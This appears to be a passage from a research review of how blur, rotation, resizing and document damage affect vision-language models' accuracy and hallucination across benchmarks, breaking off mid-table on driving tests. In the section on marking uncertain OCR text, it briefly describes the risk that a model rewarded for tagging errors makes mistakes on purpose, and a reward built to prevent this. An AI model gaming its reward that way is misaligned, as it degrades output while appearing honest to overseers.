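Resizing is easy to overlook because software does it automatically. A phone app may shrink a photograph before uploading it, a server may resize it again to save memory, and the model's software then resizes it to fit the encoder. None of these steps produces an error message, and the user normally sees only the original. If a kitchen photograph 3,000 pixels wide shrinks to 336, a knife 100 pixels long becomes 11 pixels long and fits inside a single patch, though the user can still see it clearly on the phone.

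However, the 30-point loss from enlargement is probably not typical of ordinary resizing. Enlarging an image should not remove any information. Shrinking it to 15% of its size destroys a lot of detail, yet this caused a loss of only 5 to 10 points, depending on the model family. A model that scales every image to a fixed size would also shrink an enlarged image, and should receive almost the original picture.

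The listed settings for enlargement give only the factor (1.5, 3 or 6). If the software cropped the enlarged picture to its original dimensions, a factor of 6 would leave 1/36 of the scene, and most of the drop in score would come from missing content. The mild setting, which lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, is a better guide to everyday resizing. Scores on AMBER also fell only slightly at a quarter of the resolution, which suggests that moderate shrinking does little harm when the questions are about large, clear objects.

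Other work supports the finding about warping. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 18 kinds of image damage and found that elastic distortion, rain, shot noise and zoom blur did the most harm. The researchers also trained software to repair the images before the models processed them. The repairs improved Gemini's answers on images with rain but worsened them on elastically distorted images, so cleaning up an image can introduce new errors.

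### Distortions that change the correct answer

Some of the simplest changes were among the most harmful. Turning the image upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 strong distortions caused. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points, mirroring the image by 6.9 and removing the colour by 3.2.

Some of these losses occur because *VLM-RobustBench* marks answers against the original answer key even when a distortion changes what the image shows. Mirroring a kitchen photograph, for example, moves a cup from the left of a bowl to the right, so a model that describes the mirrored picture correctly loses a point. Inverting the colours makes a red cup look cyan, and a greyscale image gives no basis for naming the cup's colour. Questions about image style had the largest average loss of any MMBench category, 5.3 points, and a distortion can change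 the style itself.

*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* tested whether severe damage had made questions impossible to answer by giving people questions in which both the image and the wording were damaged. Participants answered about 80% correctly. The paper attributes a 20% drop to the damage, which assumes that people would have answered every clean question correctly. Even so, part of a model's drop in accuracy on such a test comes from questions that people could not answer either.

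### Blur and confidence in small models

Phones and robots often run compressed models, which have fewer parameters or store them less precisely. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its parameters stored in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, to SmolVLM2-500M, which uses 16 bits but has about a fifteenth as many parameters.

Erol took 100 images that both models had interpreted correctly, blurred them moderately and tested the models again. Each model got three wrong. The 95% confidence interval for each model's drop in accuracy is zero to seven percentage points, so the test doesn't establish that blur harms these models or that it affects them equally. Using only images that both models got right also favours easy images, and means the test can't detect cases where blur corrects a wrong answer.

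The 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B both scored 97% on the blurred images. On the same images before blurring, the 4-bit version scored 100% and the 16-bit version scored 97%. Erol takes this difference as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the 4-bit version started at 100% only because Erol had selected images it got right.

The models differed much more in their response to wording. Erol showed them COCO photographs and asked whether it was true that something visible was *not* shown. SmolVLM2 wrongly answered yes every time, and the 4-bit Qwen model did so 14% of the time.

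Erol also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. If confidence fell when an image was blurred, an app could use it to decide when to ask for another photograph. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens of its answer:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

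An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of √0.36, or 0.6. Expected calibration error groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

On 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the compressed Qwen model's confidence hardly varied and averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. All its answers fell into one confidence group, so its calibration error was the difference, 0.443. SmolVLM2's error was lower, at 0.228, because its confidence varied and was somewhat higher for correct answers. On COCO captions, Qwen had the lower error, at 0.087 against 0.431 for SmolVLM2, which was underconfident. However, a caption counted as correct if it shared a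 single content word with the reference.

Erol measured confidence only on clean images, so the study does not show how well an app could detect blurred images from confidence. If Qwen's confidence stayed near 0.999 on blurred images, no threshold would separate its errors from its correct answers. Erol cautions that the constant value may partly result from VQAv2's short answers. Erol also notes that the two models differ in size, precision and design, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

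### Hallucination under distortion

*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* measures hallucination itself, whereas the tests above measured wrong answers. It found that LLaVA-1.6 hallucinated more as images from a subset of AMBER were altered more strongly. The vectors that represent each image inside the model also varied more.

They connect the two findings with an inequality:

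|P(hallucination | z) − P(hallucination | μ)| ≤ L × ‖z − μ‖

Here z represents the altered image, μ is the average over many altered versions of the image, and L limits how quickly the model's output can change as its representation of the image changes. If L is 0.5 and the distance between z and μ is 0.2, the probability of a hallucination can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Like the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the inequality sets only an upper limit.

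The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.6 to represent altered versions of an image more consistently. On AMBER, the share of its responses containing a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 35.4%, while coverage hardly changed (61.0% to 60.2%). This supports the idea that unstable representations contribute to hallucination, but the same stage of training also taught the model to move its text away from hallucinated captions, which could account for some or all of the improvement.

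The earlier test of a modified LLaVA-1.5 on damaged images compared four kinds of alteration after the model had completed the full training, called INFUSE. The table summarises the results from AMBER and from HallusionBench, which uses visual illusions and misleading expectations.

| Alteration | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Small rotation | Among the best tolerated |
| Cropping to a random window, then resizing | Among the best tolerated |
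| Masking 30% or 60% of the image | Larger losses, with more hallucination on AMBER |
| Gaussian noise | Larger losses, with more hallucination on AMBER |

Masking remained harmful even though the model had been trained on images with 97% of their patches masked. All four results come from a model trained to resist such changes, so an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 might respond differently. The ranking also partly disagrees with *VLM-RobustBench*, where geometric changes were often more harmful than noise. However, the rotations in the INFUSE test were small, and the crops kept the overall scene recognisable.

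### From lost accuracy to a hallucination rate

Suppose a distortion makes a model get 30 more questions out of 100 wrong. In 12 of them, the model overlooks something visible. In another 10, the distortion has removed the evidence and the model has to guess. In 5, it reads the image correctly but reasons badly, and in the last 3 it reports something the image does not show. Accuracy falls by 30 points, but the hallucination rate rises by only 3, or by 13 if the forced guesses count.

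*VLM-RobustBench* cannot separate these cases, because its prompt asks for only the letter of the correct option. Such a prompt may also cause some of the errors. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models cope better with unusual and ambiguous images, but still often hallucinate because they tend to follow instructions strictly.

To turn these losses into a hallucination rate, researchers would first need to check what each distorted image still shows and correct the answer key. They would also need to let the model abstain, and ask about absent objects so they could count false reports separately from missed objects. For written answers, they would need to count false claims and report coverage.

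A model must also detect that an image is damaged before it can abstain for that reason. *DistortBench* (Goyal et al.) tests part of this ability with 13,500 questions about the type and severity of a distortion.

Sorting the errors afterwards is a partial substitute. Erol had GPT-4o classify 100 wrong VQAv2 answers from each compressed model, all about clean images. Excluding spatial and unclassifiable errors, SmolVLM2 failed to identify a visible object in 26% of its errors and Qwen in 28%. Most of the others gave an object the wrong colour, number or action, which would usually be a hallucination. But GPT-4o was given only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so it could not check whether a reported object was in the image.

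## How object, attribute and relation errors respond to degraded images

Object, attribute and relation errors may respond differently to the same alteration. Blurring a kitchen photograph may hide a banana or make a red cup look brown. Rotating the photograph by 90 degrees leaves every object visible, but a cup that was to the left of a bowl now appears above or below it. Comparing the three types of error requires separate scores for each type before and after the change, and few studies publish these scores.

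### Scores by type on clean images

Models' scores on the three types of error already differ on clean images. SHALE, the benchmark of computer-generated images, covers 12 visual aspects, and Yan and colleagues report each model's clean-image score on each one. The table averages those scores over their 21 models and groups the aspects by type.

| Type | Average score on each aspect |
|---|---|
| Object | Kind of object 87.5%, existence 86.7% |
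| Attribute | Written text 85.7%, colour 85.0%, posture 83.6%, shape 81.2%, number 77.9%, facial expression 77.4%, direction faced 68.6% |
| Relation | Interaction 75.3%, relative size 61.2%, position 57.8% |

The three lowest scores are all for geometric properties (position, size and orientation). Better models have the same weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 97.3% on existence but 77.3% on position.

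Photographs give a similar result. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji et al., 2024) introduced R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions about relations, along with matching questions about the objects involved. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply that InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" to 39% of the questions about absent objects and 58% of those about false relations. For Qwen-VL, the rates were 6% and 27%. Wu and colleagues mainly blame the training data, in which many relations are rare.

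Error rates also differ between types of relation. *Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates perceptual relations, such as "on" and "behind", from cognitive ones, such as "eating" and "watching". GPT-4o got 41% of the perceptual multiple-choice questions wrong but only 12% of the cognitive ones. The wrong options were random, so common sense alone may rule out many of them in the cognitive questions. A girl in a bed is probably sleeping, but a boy could be on, beside or behind a sofa. Zheng and colleagues write that perceptual errors are more common in every setting, yet on their open-ended questions six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, made more cognitive than perceptual errors.

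### Breakdowns by type when the input changes

Yan and colleagues report their results for corrupted images, adversarial noise and inserted text only as totals over SHALE's 12 aspects.

For Hallu-PI, Ding and colleagues annotated existence, number, colour and relation separately, but they break the results down only for grids of four pictures. Scores fell for every type, most of all for number, perhaps because models counted objects in the neighbouring pictures. Relation scores were the lowest. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models judge orientation and position poorly, but their relation questions ask only whether two objects touch. Because they give no breakdown for noise, blur, fog or pixelation, we cannot tell from either benchmark whether noise harms colour more than position.

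A few other tests do separate the types:

- *VLM-UQBench* (2026) counts how often blur, darkening, noise and pixelation turn a correct answer into a wrong one, with separate figures for attributes, counting and relations. It uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, and has only 56 relation questions, so each is worth nearly two percentage points.
- *FIHA* (2024) asks about objects, attributes and relations in foggy images. These are a separate source with their own questions, so fog is not the only difference from the clear images.
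- *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) scores object and relation questions separately, but only under adversarial changes.

*FIHA* also counts every question about an object's attributes and relations as hallucinated if the model gets that object's existence wrong. This rule shows a difficulty with any such comparison, because object errors can carry over into the other two categories. A relation involves two objects, so an error on either is enough. Suppose a model recognises each object 95% of the time in sharp images and 85% of the time in blurred ones. If the two recognitions are independent, it recognises both objects about 90% of the time in sharp images (0.95²) and 72% in blurred ones (0.85²). Accuracy would then fall by about 18 points on relation questions and 10 on existence questions, even if blur had no effect on how accurately the model judged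 position.

The fullest comparison by error type comes from MIOH, a multi-image benchmark, although it does not corrupt any images. Min and colleagues tested 29 models on its 3,484 questions about sets of photographs. Some questions involve small or partly hidden objects, and others show scenes that suggest an object that is absent, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. A third group increases the number of images to eight. The table gives average accuracy, with one figure calculated from the individual models' scores.

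| Task | Easy questions | Small or hidden objects | Misleading scenes | Eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 62.4% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Number | 24.3% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Attribute | 37.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Position | 46.9% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 22.2% |

Small or hidden objects, the condition closest to a loss of image detail, lowered existence scores by 11 points and position scores by less than two. Misleading scenes lowered both by 10 to 12 points. Counting scores were already close to chance, so they could not fall much further.

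Results for individual models do not match the averages closely. With small or hidden objects, GPT-5 lost 13 points each on existence and position, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost two on existence and none on position. The easy and hard questions use different photographs, so this is not a paired test. Min and colleagues also count missed objects as hallucinations.

Much of the drop in performance with many images comes from processing them together. When Min and colleagues asked about each image separately and merged the answers, every model they compared did better on existence questions than when it was given all the images at once. The same problem may have contributed to the errors on Hallu-PI's grids.

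### Relations in rotated images

Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, tested models directly on questions about relations, using rotated and noisy images. They took 3,466 questions from R-Bench, 4,107 from Reefknot and 1,632 from MMRel, a third relation benchmark, and removed duplicates. They turned the images a quarter turn clockwise and asked three commercial models the same questions, without mentioning the rotation. The table shows accuracy before and after the turn.

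| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel, yes/no | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.6% → 73.0% | 75.4% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 65.2% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |

Accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by amounts ranging from under 2 points to nearly 38 points. The largest losses were on MMRel, where the answer key is also most open to dispute.

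As with the mirrored images in *VLM-RobustBench*, the original answer key may no longer fit the picture. With the cup now above the bowl, "no" is a reasonable answer to "Is the cup left of the bowl?", but the key still requires "yes". Shin and colleagues answer this objection by saying that people mentally turn a sideways picture upright. People often do, especially when a floor or a table shows which way is up, but the prompt did not tell the models to do so, and some users may mean the picture as it appears on the screen. Shin and colleagues left geometric distortions out of their noise tests because these would invalidate the correct answers, and a quarter turn could invalidate them too.

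*MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits spatial relations to left, right, on or over, and under. It creates the "no" questions by swapping the two objects, so "Is the cup left of the bowl?" is paired with "Is the bowl left of the cup?" A model that judges positions as they appear in the rotated picture answers "no" to both and scores 50%. GPT-5.1's 58.8% and Gemini's 53.3% are not far above that.

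In the full MMRel, 52% of the yes/no questions are spatial. If the selection used by Shin and colleagues has the same mix, and GPT-5.1 was about equally accurate on each kind of question, a purely literal reading would cost it:

0.52 × (89.8 − 50) ≈ 21 points

That is about two thirds of the 31 points it lost. The true share could be larger or smaller, because Shin and colleagues do not state the mix. It would be smaller if the models recognised that a cup is still "on" a table when the picture is sideways.

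A literal reader would not be hallucinating either, because it answers "no" to every such question. Separate counts of false "yes" and false "no" answers would show how much of the loss comes from false "no" answers, but Shin and colleagues report only accuracy.

Literal reading cannot explain all of these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.5% on MMRel, lower than either a literal reader or random guessing would score on a balanced set. Gemini lost 27 points on R-Bench and GPT-5.1 lost less than two, although both were tested on the same pictures and questions and scored with the same answer key. Either Gemini handled the rotation much worse, or many of its replies were in a form that the scoring did not accept.

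Rotating the images by 180 degrees would have been a more revealing test. Shin and colleagues excluded this rotation partly because, they say, it largely preserves the arrangement of objects, but it swaps left with right and top with bottom. A model that judged positions from the rotated image as shown would get every left–right question in MMRel wrong, while one that corrected for the rotation would get them right.

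### A model with the same score at every angle

Shin and colleagues also tested five open models on R-Bench with the images rotated in each direction. Four lost between 1.4 and 6.0 points, with little difference between the directions. The fifth, DeepSeek-Janus, scored 64.66% on the upright images and on both rotated sets.

This is more likely to reflect a fixed answer than robustness. In R-Bench's questions about whole images, the correct answer is "yes" 65.1% of the time, so a model that always says "yes" would score about 65%. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions before scoring. DeepSeek-Janus's score in the published tables suggests that Shin and colleagues kept the imbalance, though they do not say so.

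If it is right, the other four models' scores of 78–81% on upright images are only 13 to 17 points higher than a model would get by always answering "yes". Qwen2-VL's six-point loss would then be almost half of its advantage over a model that ignores the image.

### Relations under noise and blur

For the noise tests, Shin and colleagues used impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), Gaussian blur, pixelation and stronger colour saturation, all at the second severity level. They tested only GPT-5.1, and the table gives its accuracy on Reefknot.

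| Questions | Clean | Range over the four alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual, multiple choice | 74.1% | 62.2–64.8% |
| Perceptual, yes/no | 72.0% | 69.4–70.2% |
| Cognitive, multiple choice | 95.4% | 91.9–92.6% |
| Cognitive, yes/no | 80.6% | 75.1–77.2% |

A loss of 9 to 12 points on the perceptual multiple-choice questions is large for mild damage. In *VLM-RobustBench*, four fifths of the mild distortions lowered a model's score by at most one point. The perceptual questions number roughly 390, judging by the published percentages, so the loss means about 40 more wrong answers, too many to dismiss as chance.

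Two details make it doubtful that image damage caused the whole loss. First, the order reverses with yes/no questions, where scores fall more for cognitive relations than for perceptual ones. Second, the four alterations produced nearly the same score, although blur removes fine detail and saturation only strengthens the colours. Some other difference between the clean run and the altered ones could have contributed. Repeating the clean run would help to rule this out, but Shin and colleagues do not report doing so.

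The four alterations had less effect on the other two benchmarks. On MMRel, they lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Shin and colleagues report drops of 9.0 to 11.8 points on R-Bench, but they seem to have used the wrong baseline. Each drop equals MMRel's score on unaltered images, 89.83%, minus the R-Bench score on altered images. The table compares the published drops with the change from R-Bench's own score on unaltered images, 80.15%.

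| Alteration | R-Bench accuracy | Published drop | Change from R-Bench's own clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 80.84% | 8.99 | +0.69 |
| Impulse noise | 80.35% | 9.48 | +0.20 |
| Pixelation | 80.24% | 9.59 | +0.09 |
| Saturation | 78.04% | 11.78 | −2.11 |

On this reading of the tables, three of the four alterations had practically no effect on R-Bench. The small gains are unsurprising, since a gain of 0.69 points is about 24 questions out of 3,466, and *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier findings that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy.

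### Prompts, orientation correction and denoising

Shin and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the effect of rotation on GPT-5.1's accuracy on Reefknot. Stating in the prompt that the image had been rotated barely improved accuracy. Turning the image upright before giving it to the model brought accuracy to within half a percentage point of its level on the original images for all four groups of questions. On the perceptual multiple-choice questions, for example, accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 74.1% for the original images.

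A small separate program correctly detected the orientation more than 99% of the time. Vision-language models do worse at this task, and *RotBench* (2025) reports that even choosing among only four possible rotations is difficult for leading models. But failing to notice the rotation cannot be GPT-5.1's only difficulty, since telling it about the rotation hardly helped.

Turning the images upright makes them match the answer key again. This correction therefore works whether the models' original answers were real errors or were accurate for the rotated images, so it does not settle the dispute over MMRel.

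The test also used only images that needed correcting. In practice, most photographs are probably upright already, and the program could turn some of them by mistake. If 10 images in 1,000 were sideways and the program wrongly turned 0.5% of the rest, it would correct about 10 images and spoil about 5.

Denoising, which uses software to restore damaged images, raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMRel by 1.7 to 2.8 points. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur and pixelation and about half of that lost to saturation. Denoising generally worked better than describing the noise in the prompt. On R-Bench, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that denoising cannot restore relational reasoning when noise is severe, but the noise had caused almost no loss relative to R-Bench's own clean score, so there was little accuracy to recover.

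The gains may also be harder to achieve in practice. Shin and colleagues chose among restored images using standard quality measures that compare each image with the clean original, but a user who uploads a blurred photograph usually doesn't have one.

### Which type is most sensitive

Spatial relations are probably the type most sensitive to rotation. Rotating an image keeps its objects and colours, so the correct answers about them stay the same, but it changes the meaning of "left of" or makes it unclear. This ranking rests mostly on that reasoning, because Shin and colleagues asked no object or attribute questions for comparison. The losses of 4 to 7 points on Reefknot are a better guide to real errors than the losses on MMRel, because many of Reefknot's relations, such as "in", "behind" and "eating", stay true in a sideways picture.

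The evidence on noise and blur is not enough to rank the three types of error. GPT-5.1's results cover only relations, and the loss ranges from none to 12 points depending on the benchmark and the form of the question. When objects are small or partly hidden, MIOH suggests a different order, with existence losing the most.

On clean images, models made more errors about relations than about objects in SHALE, R-Bench and the easy questions in MIOH. It is less certain that relations also cause more errors than attributes, because models in MIOH did better on position than on attributes or counting. A test limited to objects, such as POPE, therefore probably underestimates hallucination for people who ask where things are, even if all their photographs are sharp and upright.

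## Tests in simulated working conditions: documents, driving and video

The tests of blur, warping and rotation above mostly ask general questions about photographs. Other tests simulate particular jobs, such as reading a damaged receipt, describing traffic from a car's cameras or following a video. In these jobs, damage often removes the detail the question is about, such as one digit of a price. The model should then answer that it cannot tell, so the results depend heavily on how a test scores that answer.

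### Documents with unreadable characters

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. They blurred or covered parts of the answers and set a different rule for each degree of legibility:

- The model must copy a legible character exactly.
- It must include a partly hidden character that a person could still recognise, and mark it as damaged.
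- It must leave a space in place of an unreadable character.

One of their examples is the word "Beautiful" with the "e" partly covered and the "t" and "i" completely covered. Six letters are legible, one is partly hidden and two are unreadable. If each unreadable letter becomes one space, the correct final answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful". The scoring compares this with the model's answer:

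score = 1 − (single-character changes needed ÷ length of the longer text)

If a model writes "Beautiful", its answer is two changes away from the correct one, so it scores 7/9, or 78%, even though it has invented both letters. If it leaves the two spaces but misreads the final "l", its answer is one change away and scores 89%. The score counts both invented characters and ordinary misreadings as errors, so it is not a hallucination rate.

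Guessing missing digits can do more harm than guessing the missing letters of "Beautiful". On a food label with one digit of the carbohydrate value covered, the correct answer left a gap for that digit ("5 .1g"), but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "54.1g".

The legibility labels came partly from two of the models being tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. He and colleagues explain in the conference version that each model judged whether a cropped character was visible, and human experts settled the disagreements. If both models misjudged a character in the same way, no person would have caught the mistake.

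The table shows average scores for characters that were clear, characters that were not, and the final answer.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6% | 32.8% | 17.0% | 22.1% |
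| InternVL3-38B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.1% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after special training | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

These scores are surprisingly low for clear characters, and most models did better on the unclear ones. Difficulty seeing the characters would produce the opposite pattern. The models had to classify the characters as well as read them, so the unusual answer format may explain some of the low scores. The published table also contains likely copying errors. For example, the rows for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models are identical.

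The last row shows a model that He and colleagues trained for this task. They fine-tuned it on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for handling clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer correctly. When they rewarded only clear characters, the model scored 44.2% on unclear ones, compared with 61.3% with all three rewards. The trained model beat GPT-4o by 28 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 23. Its advantage would probably shrink on other documents, because some of its training documents came from the same receipt collection as part of the test, and the training also taught it the expected format.

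### Reasoning about damaged documents and charts

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested how well models read text and then calculate or draw a conclusion from it. OCR, or optical character recognition, means converting an image of text into machine-readable text. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions, with 482 about documents, receipts, handwriting, street text and similar material, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They applied five distortions at three strengths each and tested 18 systems.

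Each model's worst-case retention is its accuracy under the most harmful of the 15 settings divided by its accuracy on clean images. GPT-5.2 answered 74.7% of the document questions correctly on clean images and had a worst-case retention of 0.799, so its lowest accuracy was about 60%. The table gives accuracies calculated this way.

| Model | Documents, clean → worst | Charts, tables and diagrams, clean → worst |
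|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 74% | 71.5% → 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% → 60% | 71.8% → 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 79.7% → 70% | 78.2% → 49% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9% → 50% | 61.5% → 40% |

The Qwen model had the best clean score on charts, tables and diagrams, but Gemini 3 Flash was well ahead of it under the worst distortion. Across all 18 systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.826 for documents and 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. A major cause of the losses was colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of an image apart by three to five pixels. At its highest setting, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams.

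Choosing the lowest of 15 scores somewhat exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because some scores are low partly by chance. Average losses were smaller, and most models kept about 85 to 98% of their clean accuracy.

Two distortions together can also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In a small follow-up test, GPT-5.1 answered 61.6% of the document questions correctly on clean images but 49.0% on images with both pixelation and snow. That loss of 12.7 points was 1.91 times the sum of the losses from each distortion alone. Other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects.

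Before building the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues compared 18 candidate distortions in a pilot with 100 questions and six models. They matched the distortions on a measure of how different two images look to people, but the average loss still ranged from 2% of clean accuracy for frost to 46% for pixelation. *VLM-RobustBench* similarly found that visible severity is a poor guide to lost accuracy when comparing different kinds of damage.

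Cheng and colleagues then left pixelation out because it made characters unrecognisable and questions effectively unsolvable. That is sensible for a test of reasoning, but it removed the cases in which a model should abstain. They also prompted models to give only the answer, so a wrong total does not show whether the model misread a digit, invented one or made an arithmetic mistake. OCR-Robust measures how much models' accuracy falls, not how often they hallucinate, and Cheng and colleagues state that they did not aim to simulate real-world damage.

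Accuracy scores can't show how badly some models fail. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested models on the script used for Hindi and found that blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.6% to 111.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because every extra character counts as an error. The error rate of Unlimited-OCR, which blocks repeated phrases, rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%, so DeepSeek-OCR probably repeated the same text many times on some pages.

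### Text that models correct without saying so

A model can also misreport text that is sharp. For the Amazon study *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) created 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and changed about 5% of the characters. In English, they shuffled the inner letters of words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for lookalikes or replaced them at random. They then asked 15 systems to copy out the text. Every altered word was legible, so the image always contained the correct answer and the systems never needed to abstain.

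Models often wrote the expected word instead of the one on the page. Replacing "prbolem" with "problem" may make a note easier to read, but it makes the transcript inaccurate. This matters in legal and medical records, where a reader may need to know exactly what was written.

The table shows results for English pages with shuffled letters. Tesseract is a traditional OCR program, and olmOCR is a vision-language model specialised in reading documents.

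| System | Error rate on shuffled words | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Error rate on unaltered words, compared with a clean page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.7% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 0.4% → 2.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 1.3% → 7.9% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 0.4% → 3.8% |

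Lee and colleagues describe the restoration figures as shares of all altered words, but their categories add up to 100% without including correct copies, so the figures must be shares of the errors. On that reading, olmOCR silently corrected about 3% of the shuffled words, not 59%.

The last column may matter more in practice. Shuffling letters in about 7% of the words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words sevenfold. Since most words were untouched, they accounted for roughly nine in ten of its errors. A few typing mistakes in a contract could therefore make a model's copy less reliable even in clauses without mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B had the same error rate on clean pages, but Qwen3.5-4B made six times as many errors on untouched words when others were shuffled, while Gemini 3 Flash hardly showed this effect.

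Lee and colleagues also highlighted single words and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. The model restored 4.9% of words with shuffled letters and 6.0% of those with lookalike letters, but none of the words made of random letters. This fits the language-prior account, because random letters leave no familiar word to restore. Among the shuffled words, the model restored 8 to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

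A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. In an earlier version of the study, Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on scientific papers with lookalike letters. When the 4-billion-parameter model misread an altered word, it restored the original 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

### Marking uncertain text

Instead of leaving a gap, a model can write down a guess and mark it as doubtful. In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tag text that it had probably got wrong. They tested it on Blur-OCR, their own collection of damaged document images. The tags reached an F1 of 0.685, a score that combines precision (the share of tagged text that is wrong) and recall (the share of wrong text that is tagged).

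Paper Notes gives further figures in a summary under the same title. Recall was 0.62 at the word level, so the model left 38% of its wrong words untagged. The F1 implies a precision of about 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the tagged words were wrong. When asked to use the same tags, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.04 and Claude Opus 4 had 0.21. The trained model read 83.9% of the words correctly, about the same as an untagged version.

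Training a model to admit errors has an obvious danger. If it earns enough for tagging mistakes, it can make mistakes on purpose. According to Paper Notes, Guan and colleagues guarded against this with a reward that is roughly:

reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × e × F

Here e is the error rate and F measures how well the tags match the errors. A transcript with 20% errors scores 0.80 without tags and 0.98 with perfect tags, while a flawless one scores 1. Tagging an error therefore raises the score, but avoiding it always raises the score more. Replacing 0.9 with 1, so that a perfectly tagged error carried no penalty, raised the F1 of the tags to 0.81 and lowered word accuracy to 76.7%.

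Guan and colleagues' tagging approach and KIE-HVQA score correct guesses differently. Suppose a model writes "Beautiful" when the "t" and "i" are covered. An ordinary reading test would give full marks. The tagging approach requires no tag because the word is right, while KIE-HVQA deducts points because nobody could have read those letters. Only KIE-HVQA's rule matches the definition of hallucination used here, since the model presents letters as seen when the image does not show them. Most users would probably prefer the guess for a familiar word, but a blank is safer for a dose or an account number.

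### Driving questions with and without images

A driving system should also detect when its cameras show too little. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions, to test whether models' answers about traffic depend on what the cameras show. They tested 12 models on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, darkness, water on the lens, a dead camera and data compression, and on black images with no visual information. The results for each kind of corruption are averages over 1,261 questions, so most of the 20,498 appear to be the same questions repeated under different conditions.

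The questions cover four tasks: perception (how a nearby object is moving), prediction (what it will do next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (how the car itself will steer and change speed). GPT-3.5 scored each answer and its explanation out of 100. The table shows scores with clean images, corrupted images and no image.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B | People (clean, corrupted) |
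|---|---|---|---|
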